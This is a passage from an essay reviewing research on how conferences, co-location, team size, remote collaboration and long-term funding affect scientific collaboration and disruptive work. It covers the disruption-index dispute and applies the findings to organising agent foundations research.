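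About 15.6% of participants in these conferences later wrote a paper with another participant they had not presented with. The cancellation lowered this figure by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports that the researchers expected 624 joint papers from the 2012 participants but found 548. The loss was clearest among people at different institutions, who presumably had fewer other chances to meet.

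Campos and colleagues found no clear effect on how many papers people published in total, so some of those who missed the meeting may have worked with someone else. The meetings that took place seem to have led to better partnerships, since joint papers by their participants appeared in journals ranked about five places higher than those by people due to attend the cancelled meeting. De Leon and McQuillin (2016), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to study the papers on the programme, and estimated that presenting a paper at the conference raises its chance of being cited within two years by five percentage points.

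The hurricane was unrelated to anyone's research, so the study is unusually good evidence that meetings lead to partnerships that would not otherwise form. But the association's meeting has about 3,000 presenters, most of whom give short talks on finished or nearly finished papers, so the study is little help in judging whether people benefit from spending a week working on problems together, as they do at AIM.

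### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomized who met whom at three evening events in early 2012. Harvard Medical School was offering up to $800,000 for medical imaging projects, and applicants had to attend one of the events. The researchers assigned about 400 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes looking at each other's posters. Afterwards all participants received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details, so people who had been in different rooms could still find each other.

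Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, a difference of 75%. Only 52 pairs applied together. Of these, 19 were from the same room, where about 11 would have been expected without any effect, so the result rests on about eight pairs. Slides from the Innovation Growth Lab give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, and in the simplest model the effect is significant only at the 10% level.

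Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary colocation and collaborative discovery*, studied Gordon Research Conferences, which are closer to small closed workshops. They usually last about five days, cover one topic and keep discussions off the record. The sample consists of more than 1,200 people who attended 15 of these conferences in the natural sciences, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*. Campos and colleagues report that Chai and Freeman compared the attendees with a matched group who did not attend, and inferred that the conferences had a positive effect on collaboration. However, researchers can match people on their publication records but not easily on whether they were looking for a collaborator, and people who attend a conference to find one might have found one anyway.

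All three studies are mainly about finding partners, which is probably a smaller problem in agent foundations. Forty researchers make only 780 possible pairs, and many already know each other. A meeting of the usual people introduces few strangers, so this evidence supports inviting newcomers, as MIRI did in 2015. It also suggests that online profiles and posts are a poor substitute for in-person introductions, since Harvard's researchers had the booklet and still favoured people from their own room.

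*The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows*, a study of scientists who review grants for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is more relevant to people who already know of each other. It uses the timing of review panels to compare pairs of scientists before and after they met. Scientists who served together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they met. This is some support for bringing the same group back, as AIM does with its SQuaREs. But people may also cite colleagues they have met because they remember them, without having learned more from them.

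### A score for disruption

A count of citations can't distinguish a paper that starts a new subject from one that completes an old one. The **disruption index**, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, is an attempt to do so. It is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index ranges from −1 to 1. The idea is that if readers stop citing what a paper was built on, the paper has replaced it. If they keep citing both, the paper has developed it. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017, according to Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough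 Ideas*.

For example, suppose paper P has one reference, Q. Six later papers cite only P, two cite both, and two cite only Q. The index is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The other rows in the table show the same paper with different reference lists.

| Reference list of P | F | B | R | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Q and a standard textbook | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.13 |
| Nothing, because the database lost the list | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

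In the second row, P also cites a textbook. One of the six papers that cited only P cites the textbook too, as do five papers on other subjects. P contains the same ideas, but its score falls by two thirds. In the third row, the database has no references for P, so every paper that cites P counts as citing none of P's references, and P gets the highest possible score.

In 2023 Park and colleagues reported that science had become much less disruptive over several decades. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that the data included many papers with a disruption score of exactly 1, which a bug in the plotting software had left out of the charts. In one database of 40 million papers, 8.9 million scored exactly 1, and 97% of those had no recorded references. The researchers looked up 100 of these papers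 and found that 93 did have references in the original. Removing the papers that scored exactly 1 made the decline almost completely disappear. Older papers were more likely to have missing references, so the reported decline mostly reflected better record-keeping over time.

### Small teams and large teams

The best-known result about team size uses the same index. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of a 2019 *Nature* article, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. A single author was about as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Teams of ten were more likely to write a highly cited paper, but very few of these papers were among the most disruptive.

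People who work alone may also choose different problems, so Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes, and controlled for each paper's subject. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as computing, including theoretical computer science, the large field closest to agent foundations. Researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data left out conference papers.

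Missing references do not seem to explain the result. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, left out all papers with fewer than five recorded references and still found that the index fell as teams grew. They argue that the cause is longer reference lists, the effect in the second row of the table. Larger teams cite more references, and among the 47 million papers in the study's sample, the index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 items. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, the index rose with team size.

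Deleting references changes which earlier work a paper appears to build on, so Huang and Xie also proposed a measure that calculates the index for each reference separately and takes the average. In the example, P scores 0.40 against Q and 0.46 against the textbook, so its average is 0.43 instead of 0.13. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also ranks a Nobel Prize paper above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

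Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu had also led the original study. They pointed out that Huang and Xie's new measure can hardly ever be negative for an important paper. A reference can produce a negative score only if it has more than half as many citations as the paper that cites it, and most references of a famous paper have far fewer. For example, a 1995 paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, from sodium atoms, a few months after another group had made one from rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the original index, which seems right for work that extended an earlier discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. A measure that gives nearly all important papers high scores will be good at finding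 prizewinners, but it does not necessarily measure disruption.

Lin, Yang and Wu also compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40) and found that teams were more likely than single authors to write one in the lowest 5% by disruption, meaning one that strongly develops earlier work. This is a good answer to the claim that reference lists explain the whole effect of team size. But the comparison doesn't test the more famous half of the original claim, that small teams write more of the highly disruptive papers.

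The result also depends on how long researchers wait before counting citations. Petersen and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger teams were slightly more disruptive, once they allowed for the number of references and citations. A reply by Lin, Li and Wu, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), reproduced this with citations from the first five years, but found that small teams were more disruptive with ten years or more. They think this is because small teams' papers take longer to attract attention. Huang and Xie's reversal appears for every period from 2 to 30 years, so waiting longer does not settle the dispute.

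Researchers still disagree about the direction of the effect, so it would be unwise to choose the size of a research group based on this debate. The debate also applies poorly to agent foundations, because the contrast is mostly between one or two authors and ten or more, whereas the papers on FairBot and on factored space models had six authors each. The index also needs many later papers to work well. If only five count towards a score, a single added reference in one of them can change the score by 0.4. The possible delay is more useful to know about, because it may be too early to judge a theory paper by its first five years of citations.

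### Living in different cities

Lin, Frey and Wu's study of remote teams covers 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. They counted a team as onsite if all its members worked in the same city. Onsite teams had a disruption index above zero on 28% of their papers, compared with 22% for teams whose members were on average more than 600 kilometres apart.

Most of this difference comes from factors other than distance. Before adjustment, remote teams of all kinds were about 4.8 percentage points less likely than onsite teams to write a disruptive paper. After the researchers adjusted for team size, period, field and experience, and compared each author's papers with one another, the gap was 0.9 points (20.4% against 19.5%). They did not adjust for the length of the reference list, so if Huang and Xie are right about the index, the remaining gap could partly be an artefact.

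The study also has evidence that does not depend on the index. Lin, Frey and Wu collected statements of who did what from 89,575 papers in four journals, and identified 21,373 scientists who had worked in both onsite and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research on 63% of their onsite papers and 51% of their remote ones. Their share of the experimental work hardly changed. Among pairs who had worked together both ways, the chance that both helped conceive a project fell from 33.5% onsite to 28.3% remotely. Remote teams introduced a new scientific concept in 0.32% of papers, compared with 0.40% for onsite teams.

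These figures are probably the most relevant in this literature, because conceiving research and introducing concepts are much closer than citation counts to finding a question and fixing a definition. They are evidence for working in the same place at the early stages. However, the comparison of concepts does not adjust for other differences between the teams, and the statements come mostly from experimental science, where a distant colleague may join only to run one analysis. Two theorists writing a paper by email have no experiments to divide up, so both probably have to think about the main idea.

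Distance made the most difference when one author was much better known than the other. In onsite teams, the chance that two authors both helped to conceive the work was about 34%, whether or not they had similar numbers of citations. In remote teams, it fell from 33% for authors with equal citations to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many as the other. Organisers of mentored fellowships therefore have a reason to put newcomers in the same city as their mentors if they want the newcomers to help conceive the work as well as carry it out.

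The study can't show whether short meetings are enough, because it classifies teams only by where their members are employed. A remote team that meets for a week every year would be in the same category as one whose members have never met. LaVictoire was at the University of Wisconsin when he and his co-authors met in Berkeley to work on cooperation between programs, so their team would probably count as remote.

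### Long grants and the Fields Medal

Wu and colleagues found an exception to the advantage of small teams. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that a small team with a grant has to stick to its plan. The finding depends on the disputed disruption index, but it is a reason for funders to consider grants that don't require a plan.

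The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biomedical researchers for several years at a time, lets them change direction and is lenient if early work fails. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the institute's investigators with similar scientists on shorter grants.

Selection makes any difference between the two groups hard to interpret. The institute employs experts to find people who are about to do important work, and a comparison group with similar past records can't fully correct for what those experts noticed. Its investigators also receive more money and prestige than most NIH grantees, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer grant from that of a larger one. Extra money pays for staff and equipment in a laboratory, but a theorist mainly needs a salary. Any benefit of freedom might therefore carry over to agent foundations, but the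 benefit of a bigger budget would not.

Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, studied mathematicians, who are closer to theorists in this respect. They compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less as they began to study unfamiliar topics.

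The Fields Medal made its winners less productive, measured by the number of papers they published. In a field where researchers are still looking for the right questions, the winners' move to unfamiliar topics might be worth more than the lost papers, but Borjas and Doran's comparison of publication rates doesn't measure that. A medal is also very different from a fellowship, because it brings fame and invitations as well as freedom, and goes to people who have already done outstanding work and mostly have secure jobs. Fields medallists are so few and so unusual that their behaviour is weak evidence about how a young researcher would use a three-year grant.

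Unlike a Fields Medal, which is permanent, support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute can end after a review, which gives its investigators a reason to keep producing results. A funder in agent foundations could likewise offer several years of freedom, with renewal that is not automatic, and should expect some of the work to fail. It would also need reviewers who can recognise a promising definition before anyone has cited it.
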